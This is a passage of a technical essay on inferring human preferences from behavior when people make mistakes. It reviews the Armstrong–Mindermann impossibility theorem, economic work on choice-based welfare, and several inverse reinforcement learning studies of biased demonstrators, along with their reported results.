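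- The indifferent planner returns $\pi$ for every reward. Its partner is a reward of zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its partner, $R_\pi$, gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward. Its partner is $-R_\pi$.

The table compares them with a more reasonable account, in which Ann wants to eat less cake, answers honestly and gives in when she sees a slice.

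| Account of Ann | Reward for eating | Declining | Saying "less" | Saying "I'm happy as I am" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Reasonable | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four accounts predict her behavior perfectly, but they have very different implications for a helper. On the indifferent account, nothing the helper does matters to her. On the greedy account, she never makes a mistake, because she values both eating cake and saying that she wants less. In a talk about the result, Armstrong described this as the view that every decision of our lives is the best we could have made. On the anti-greedy account, everything she does is a mistake. Only the reasonable account would lead the helper to move the cake out of sight.

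A learner can't choose among these accounts by their accuracy, a point Christiano (2015) had already stressed in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, he thought, finding a reasonable approximation to what the person wants would be a wide-open problem. A perfectly accurate model of a person lets a machine imitate her but not improve on her decisions. To improve on them, the machine needs a model of her mistakes, which Christiano called "the main affair". He thought simple error models were good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

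Simplicity fails to exclude the degenerate accounts because they are cheap to build. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair $(p, R)$. Add a routine that applies the planner to the reward, and the program produces $\pi$. Then add a routine that turns $\pi$ into a planner that ignores its input, and attach a reward of zero. The result is a program for the indifferent pair, so

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c,$$

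where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner and $c$ is the length of the added routines. This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest. The greedy pair needs only a loop to find the largest reward and a check of whether an action is the one $\pi$ prescribes. The anti-greedy pair also needs two minus signs.

Negating both the planner and the reward leaves the behavior unchanged. The planner $-p$ flips the sign of the reward and then does what $p$ would do, so $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so the pair $(-p, -R)$ is also compatible. Negating both again recovers the original pair, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most $c$. The reasonable account of Ann therefore has a counterpart of similar complexity, in which she wants the cake and lies about it.

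Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language in which the conversions take at most $c$ bits, and call such a language reasonable if $c$ is intuitively small. Some condition of this kind is necessary because one could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the reasonable account of Ann and every other account takes millions of symbols. There is no agreed definition that excludes such languages, though loops, comparisons and minus signs are short in ordinary ones.

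"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" conjectures, but does not prove, that the reasonable planner-reward pair is markedly more complex than the degenerate ones. It gives three arguments. The first is that a reasonable account must quantify every bias. In one experiment it cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. The second is that people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explain the same behavior differently, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. The third is that philosophers and economists have long sought a simple way to infer preferences from behavior without finding one.

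These arguments make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it. The numbers that describe Ann's biases lengthen the reasonable account, but they also lengthen any program for her policy, since her biases affect what she does. Disagreement about rationality is better evidence. If observers could differ on a thousand independent questions about which of her choices were mistakes, specifying one set of answers would take a thousand bits. But if the shortest program for her behavior computes what she wants and then how she falls short, it already contains the answers, and the reasonable account is about as simple as any other. Christiano's reason to doubt that the program works this way is that human decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, so there may be no simple goal behind them.

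### Objections

If the reasonable account were ten bits shorter than its rivals, a simplicity prior would favor it over each of them by about a thousand to one. The theorem limits the difference in length to $c$ bits, but $c$ may be large. A NIPS referee of an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) made this criticism and asked for an upper limit on $c$. The referee also wanted better support for the assumption that the reasonable pair is complex, and raised the paper's score after the authors explained that assumption.

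Here the prior alone determines which account the learner chooses. Normally, a learner that starts with a slightly wrong prior corrects it as data come in, but this learner already has the whole policy, so no later observation can correct the prior. The programming language may also affect the choice, since the account in which Ann wants less cake may be a few bits shorter in one language and the account in which she lies a few bits shorter in another.

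Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If the learner also counts running time, the indifferent pair still counts as simple, because it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. If only the reward has to be simple, the learner picks the zero reward, and if only the planner has to be simple, it picks the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could then use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

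Physicists can set up new starting conditions and see what happens, but nobody can give Ann a new reward function and see what her planner does with it. Paying her to decline the cake comes close, but how much she cares about money is part of what the learner is trying to find out. This difference is one reply to some critics, who say that the argument proves too much because simplicity is still useful in physics, even though a law that merely lists every event could also "explain" the history of the universe.

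Evidence about the brain is more promising, because two people can behave identically for different reasons. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he would win. Her action is the same either way, but examining the algorithm she follows could show which explanation is correct.

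This goes beyond the theorem, which concerns only policies. But the observer has to know that a certain quantity in Alice's head represents her chance of winning, and quantities in the brain are not labeled with what they represent. In a forum comment to Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it would help only with a further function that extracts beliefs, preferences and biases from the model.

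Asking Ann what she wants would not settle the question, because her answers are already part of her policy and of Christiano's table, and all the accounts above predict them. Her answers are evidence of her preferences only if the learner assumes that she knows them and reports them fairly honestly. These assumptions are sensible but can fail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of the questions changed what people said about their values.

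### What people assume about each other

In everyday life, people seem to do what the theorem rules out. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, point out that we routinely recognize others' goals even when their actions fail, and can step in to help. Their system also infers goals from failed attempts, but they give it a model of how agents plan, in which agents search for a while, act and then plan again.

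Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people who agree about each other's aims must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. These normative assumptions, as they call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. In the forum post *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong notes that even people in seventh-century China, whose ideas about society would seem very alien, were typical compared with the full range of possible minds. If people are so alike, each of us can use our own mind as a rough guide to others, but a machine can't do this unless someone builds the assumptions in.

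These assumptions can greatly change what the learner infers from the same behavior. Suppose that, before observing Ann, the learner thinks she is equally likely to want cake or to want less of it. It assumes that nine people in ten act on what they want and, independently, that nine in ten answer honestly. Her eating then favors "wants cake" by nine to one and her answer favors "wants less" by nine to one, so the odds remain even. Now suppose instead that everyone who wants cake eats it and that four in five of those who want less eat it anyway, with the honesty assumption unchanged. Someone who wants cake would eat it and say "less" with probability $1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$, and someone who wants less would do so with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. The odds that Ann wants less cake are now about seven to one.

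Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. The comparison is closest when the reward is meant to guide what a helper should do, because calling one of Ann's choices a mistake implies that she should have chosen differently. It is looser when the reward is meant to describe what she wants, because that may be a fact about her mind, and the theorem shows only that her behavior doesn't reveal it.

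### Mistakes and preferences in economics

Economists had reached a similar result in a different way, and it holds even for perfectly rational people. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, allow a person's happiness to depend on the options she had as well as the one she chose. They prove that any pattern of choices is then consistent with any set of options being the one that makes her happiest. Adding the same amount of happiness to every outcome in one set of options doesn't change her choice from that set, but it makes her better off facing it. Ann's choices about cake are therefore consistent with her being happiest in an office where nobody offers her any.

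Letting her decide whether her colleague should stop bringing it doesn't settle the matter. She might never ask him to stop because asking would make her feel weak, yet be happier if he stopped on his own. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* traces this kind of problem to guilt, pride and other feelings that come from making a choice oneself.

Kőszegi and Rabin are still optimistic about learning from choices, provided that economists state their extra assumptions. Their companion article, *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, shows how an assumption about money can reveal a mistake. After a coin lands heads three times, a woman prefers a bet that pays \$85 on heads and \$120 on tails to one that pays \$120 on heads and \$90 on tails. Before any tosses, she prefers the second bet. If the coin doesn't affect how much she likes money, she must believe that tails is "due". Suppose that,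 after three heads, she also prefers 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. Given her mistaken belief, this shows that she likes oranges more than apples.

If a gambler bets on tails after three heads, someone determined to call her rational could say that she simply enjoys making that bet, and no choice of hers could refute this. Kőszegi and Rabin prefer to explain the bet as a mistake because that explanation makes general predictions in advance. They also recommend measuring happiness directly, and cite a study which found that people likely to smoke were happier where tobacco taxes were higher. Policymakers can use this finding without deciding whether smoking is a mistake, as long as they trust the measure of happiness.

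Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid the search for hidden preferences by defining welfare in terms of choice. Roughly, one option is better than another if a person never chooses the second when the first is available. This rule never overrules a person's choices, but it can't rank options when those choices conflict. If Ann decides today not to eat cake tomorrow, then eats it when tomorrow comes, the rule ranks neither option above the other. Some would trust her earlier decision because she wasn't tempted when she made it. Others would trust the later one because she fully appreciates the cake only when it is in front of her. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". Asking Ann which decision should count doesn't help, because she would have to answer before the cake arrives, which would favor the earlier decision.

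To narrow the ambiguity, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices that people make while misunderstanding their options. For example, when American visitors to Britain look the wrong way before crossing the road, we shouldn't infer that they want to be hit by a car. They also use evidence from neuroscience to argue that addictive drugs disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward when users see cues associated with the drug, so choices made away from those cues are a better guide to users' preferences. But this method identifies failures to process information, so it can't resolve Ann's case if she understands what she is eating.

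Rees-Jones (2024) writes in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* that economists increasingly model people's welfare together with the forces that lead them to unwise decisions. These forces can include preferences that the researcher judges irrelevant to welfare. An economist studying Ann this way would have to decide whether her pleasure in the cake counts toward her welfare.

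## Attempts to learn biases and preferences together

Researchers can't tell from behavior alone what a person wants and how she errs, so those who try to infer both have to add assumptions. Some specify biases that psychologists have found and have an algorithm infer which ones apply. Others have the algorithm use examples to learn its own model of how the person plans.

### Writing down the possible biases

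Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote down two kinds of error: false beliefs and inconsistency over time. Many people would take \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow, but would rather have \$110 in 31 days than \$100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their minds. An ordinary discount factor can't produce this reversal, because one day's delay always shrinks a reward by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting can. It multiplies a reward at delay $d$ by

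$$\frac{1}{1+kd},$$

where a larger $k$ means more impatience. With $k = 1$ per day, \$110 tomorrow is worth only \$55 today. But \$110 in 31 days is worth about \$3.44, and \$100 in 30 days about \$3.23.

Such an agent's behavior depends on whether it foresees its own change of mind. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with someone walking to lunch in a neighborhood with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut shop. Suppose the cafe is worth 24 on arrival, a donut is worth 10, and $k = 1$ per step. The nearer donut shop is 3 steps away. The cafe is 6 steps away by a route that passes the other donut shop after 4 steps, or 7 steps away by a detour that avoids it.

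At the start, the cafe is worth $24/7 \approx 3.4$ and the nearer donut shop $10/4 = 2.5$. A naive agent assumes it will keep ranking the options as it does now, so it sets off for the cafe by the short route. At the door of the second donut shop, a donut is worth 10 and the cafe, two steps further on, is worth only $24/3 = 8$, so it goes in. A sophisticated agent predicts this switch, so it treats the short route as a 4-step walk to a donut, worth $10/5 = 2$, and takes the detour to the cafe, worth $24/8 = 3$.

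The two agents use the same formula for the expected utility of an action $a$ in state $s$ at delay $d$:

$$\mathrm{EU}_d(s,a) = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{d+1}(s',a')\big].$$

The naive and sophisticated agents differ in how they simulate the next choice, $a'$. The naive agent simulates it at delay $d+1$, as if it would still be looking ahead from today. The sophisticated agent simulates it at delay 0, which is how it will choose when the time comes. Both choose with Boltzmann noise.

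The learner then infers the demonstrator's characteristics from her path. It describes each possible demonstrator $\theta$ by her utilities, her beliefs about which restaurants are open, her type (consistent, naive or sophisticated), her $k$ and her noise level. It starts with uniform priors over bounded ranges and applies Bayes' rule, $P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$.

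Suppose the learner sees someone end up in the second donut shop. Her route was poor whether she wanted a donut or the cafe, since the other donut shop was nearer. If the learner knows that she is naive and chooses without noise, that $k = 1$ and that a donut is worth 10 to her, it can conclude that the cafe is worth between 17.5 and 30. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second one. If the learner doesn't know these things, it can't rule out other explanations, such as that she chose at random or didn't know the nearer shop was open.

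Evans and colleagues compared the learner's inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people saw the agent go to the cafe on two earlier trips, then rated explanations of either the naive or the sophisticated path. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for the naive path and to avoiding temptation for the sophisticated one. In the second experiment, people saw no earlier trips and explained a path in their own words; 31 explained the naive path and 40 the sophisticated one. The learner's three leading explanations for each path matched the subjects', and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked ahead of temptation in both. Temptation explains the paths only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, as in the example above.

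In the third experiment, 50 people saw the agent choose donuts twice and take the detour to the cafe once, then judged which it preferred. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the cafe, and 54 percent of the subjects judged that it did. A model without time inconsistency would infer a preference for donuts and treat the cafe visit as noise.

The paper gives the human result a 95 percent confidence interval of ±7 percentage points, but that is about one standard error for 50 people, since $\sqrt{0.54 \times 0.46 / 50} \approx 0.07$. The 95 percent interval is about ±14 points, so the data are consistent with an even split. The model's 0.59 also depends on its prior, and would be higher if the prior made high noise less likely. Even close agreement would show only that the model reasons as people do, not that either is right, because the agent was a path on a map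 and had no preference to check against. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human judgment.

### Learning the planner from examples

A learner that is given a list of biases may infer the wrong preferences if the list leaves out the bias that matters. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that knows only about hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late at night. An assistant trying to help her might then delete her draft so that she can write it again.

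One approach is to try to learn the demonstrator's planner, representing it with a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates the step-by-step calculation of an optimal policy. The network takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. To match the demonstrator's policies, the learner can adjust the network when the rewards are known, or adjust the reward when the network is fixed.

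To avoid the impossibility theorem, Shah and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, and added one of two further assumptions:

- Some rewards are known. Algorithm 1 trains the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then holds it fixed and infers the rewards behind another 1,000 policies.
- The demonstrator is close to optimal. Algorithm 2 first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent and uses it to make a first guess at the rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies whose rewards are unknown.

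They tested both on simulated demonstrators in random 14-by-14 gridworlds, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. Six demonstrators made no random errors: an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, and two that over- or underestimated how reliably their moves would work. The other six were the same types with Boltzmann noise added. The score is the true reward that an optimal planner earns by maximizing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

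| Method | Average of all 12 | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann noise | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Algorithm 1 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Algorithm 2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Algorithm 2 without the near-optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner, assuming near-optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

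These figures come from the paper's full table of results. The paper's text reports a score of 86.2 for Algorithm 2 with the optimal demonstrator, but the table lists that score for a variant that alternates between adjusting the network and adjusting the rewards.

The overall averages make learning the planner look better than it was. For the six demonstrators without noise, assuming optimality scored 86.6 on average, Algorithm 1 scored 86.6 and Algorithm 2 scored 87.0. For the six noisy ones, assuming Boltzmann noise scored 84.8, Algorithm 1 scored 92.5 and Algorithm 2 scored 85.8. Algorithm 2, which had no known rewards to learn from, therefore gained a point or less over the better of the two standard assumptions, though it had the advantage of not requiring anyone to know which of them to use.

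The network itself also reduced accuracy. An exact planner that wrongly treated all six noise-free demonstrators as nearly optimal averaged 95.8, well ahead of either algorithm. However, the test may have been easy. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner can score well just by finding the best square, which a biased demonstrator often reaches eventually.

The version without a near-optimal start gave the most instructive result. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4 percent of actions correctly in new gridworlds with the same rewards but different walls, compared with 63.6 percent for the full Algorithm 2. But its inferred rewards were almost useless, scoring 2.6 against 88.5. When a network and a reward are trained together, only their combination has to produce the right actions. The network can learn any mapping from rewards to actions that fits the demonstrations, such as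 one that heads for squares with low numbers. An optimal planner given the same rewards heads for high numbers, so it will go to the wrong squares. Testing predictions on new maps doesn't expose the problem, because those predictions use the same network.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, used the same gridworlds but trained a network to predict the reward directly from a policy, without learning a planner. They trained it on 5,000 policies with known rewards and used another 2,000 to choose the best version. For every type of demonstrator, the network scored close to the maximum and did at least as well as Algorithm 1. Much of Algorithm 1's shortfall therefore came from learning a planner and then inverting it rather than from ambiguity in the behavior.

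They also tried the method on a simulated robot arm. In some demonstrations, the arm reached for the wrong place, such as the mirror image of the goal. The method still inferred nearly the right reward as long as the wrong place determined where the goal was. In a harder task, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations showed it only reaching toward the goal. A policy trained on the inferred reward covered 82 percent of the distance on average, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true reward.

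But the robot had examples from 1,280 tasks, each with 10,000 states labeled with their true rewards. Such labels would be hard to get for people, because an experimenter would first have to find out their true rewards, which is the original problem. Paying people to play a game with known points would help, but they may not make the same mistakes in the game as they do elsewhere. Shah and colleagues expect biases to vary between tasks. People also improve with practice, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods, including Evans and colleagues' method, assume a policy that stays fixed over time.

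### How wrong the model can be

No model of human behavior will be exactly right, so it matters how much error a learner can tolerate. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans raised this problem in a 2017 blog post, which Shah and colleagues cite for its warning that a wrong model of bias can lead to arbitrarily bad results. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate worked out which errors the standard models tolerate when the learner has unlimited data.

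If the learner assumes the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, any mistake she makes can lead it to infer the wrong reward. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model can infer a reward with the right optimal policies even if her mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. This is guaranteed if she takes every action with nonzero probability and her most likely actions in each state are exactly the best ones. Many kinds of clumsiness meet these conditions, but strong temptation does not. If Ann wants to eat less cake but accepts a slice more often than not, her most likely action is the wrong one, and the guarantee fails.

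If the inferred reward must also rank all the other policies correctly, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about the noise level.

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor, however small the error. Potential shaping shows why. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor $\gamma_1$ and the demonstrator really uses $\gamma_2$. The learner treats any added term $\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ as harmless, but

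$$\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma_2\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s').$$

The part in brackets doesn't affect the demonstrator's choices. The rest is a bonus for reaching $s'$, and since $\Phi$ can be as large as we like, the bonus can outweigh everything she cares about even if $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are almost equal. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors in the transition probabilities. These are serious gaps, because impatience and false beliefs about what will happen are among the most common ways people depart from the standard models.

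They also show that, for any model in which behavior varies continuously with the reward, a tiny error in the observed policy can produce a large error in the inferred reward. But their proof uses rewards very close to zero, for which the demonstrator is nearly indifferent between all her options. They consider such rewards unlikely in practice.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations to measure the effect of wrong models of the demonstrator. They created biased planners by changing one part of a rational planner's calculation, such as how far it looks ahead or how likely it thinks good outcomes are. When the learner treated these biased demonstrators as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its prior. In one case, a short-sighted agent went to a small reward nearby because it couldn't see a larger one further off,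 and the learner concluded that the distant reward could not be much larger.

An approximate model of the bias was often enough, though. A learner given the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. This held even when the learner's model confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a limited planning horizon and a low discount factor.

This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount factors, which rules out a guarantee that covers every possible reward, including those with enormous shaping terms. Chan and colleagues measured average performance over a short list of candidate rewards, 64 in their main experiment. With so few candidates, a learner with a slightly wrong model may still identify the right one. How much a wrong model matters therefore depends on which rewards the learner considers possible, and the learner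 can't determine that set from behavior alone.

### When mistakes reveal more

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased demonstrator can reveal more about its preferences than a rational one if the learner models the bias correctly. In their random environments, every type of bias they tried, except unequal weighting of gains and losses, was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength of the bias.

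In their driving simulation, for example, a car had to merge into traffic, and the learner had to infer which of four rewards the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars under all four rewards, so her behavior revealed almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Watching her gave the learner about as much information as ruling out two of the four rewards would. The learner gains information when behavior varies with the reward, but a rational agent may do the same thing under many different rewards.

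Uncertainty can have the same effect without any irrationality. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the tests are conclusive, all competent doctors do the same thing, and we learn nothing about their priorities. If the tests are inconclusive, the best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack exceeds some threshold $c$. If we scale the losses from the two errors to add up to 1, $c$ is the loss from treating a healthy patient and $1-c$ is the loss from missing a heart attack. The probability at which a doctor starts to treat therefore shows how she weighs the two errors.

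Laidlaw and Russell prove that the learner can sometimes find $c$ even if the doctor ignores some of the evidence and the learner doesn't know which part. But the learner has to know how likely a heart attack is given each set of findings, and the doctor has to choose the best rule among those she considers. The result also covers only single yes-or-no decisions, where there are no later rewards to separate from immediate ones.

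Some biases remain hard to detect even when the reward is known. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who planned using only the objects they noticed, and tried to infer which objects each driver tended to overlook. They estimated a tendency to ignore traffic cones, which carried a small penalty if hit, more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that the simulated drivers usually noticed parked cars despite the bias, which made the bias that could do more harm harder to detect from ordinary behavior.

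### Real people

In all these simulations, the researchers chose the demonstrator's reward, so they could check the inferred reward against it. This check is usually impossible with real people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) inferred both a reward and a planning depth from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The method trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses an estimate for the rest. The method then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

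Allowing for limited foresight improved predictions. On trips not used in training, the method's top guess matched the person's action 64.7 percent of the time in the crossing task and 71.8 percent in the highway task, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 percent for standard adversarial IRL. But a network that copied people's actions without inferring any reward did better still, at 68.9 and 79.4 percent. As the gridworlds showed, accurate predictions are poor evidence that the inferred reward is right. The new method's rewards correlated with the standard method's, at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for the highway, but the methods are related, so both could be wrong in similar ways.

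The researchers also checked the inferred planning depth against outside evidence. People whose depth varied less between situations tended to report more anxiety (a correlation of −0.30), but after adjusting for how well they scored, the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant. On the highway, more impulsive people changed their depth more when they came close to another car. This correlation was stronger, at 0.42 after the same adjustment, but the depth measure was only weakly reproducible when the researchers retrained the model.

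They suggest a more direct test, putting people under time pressure to see whether the inferred depth falls. A drop would be good evidence that the method measures something about how people plan. To conclude that the method had also separated planning from preferences, we would have to assume that people in a hurry still want the same things.
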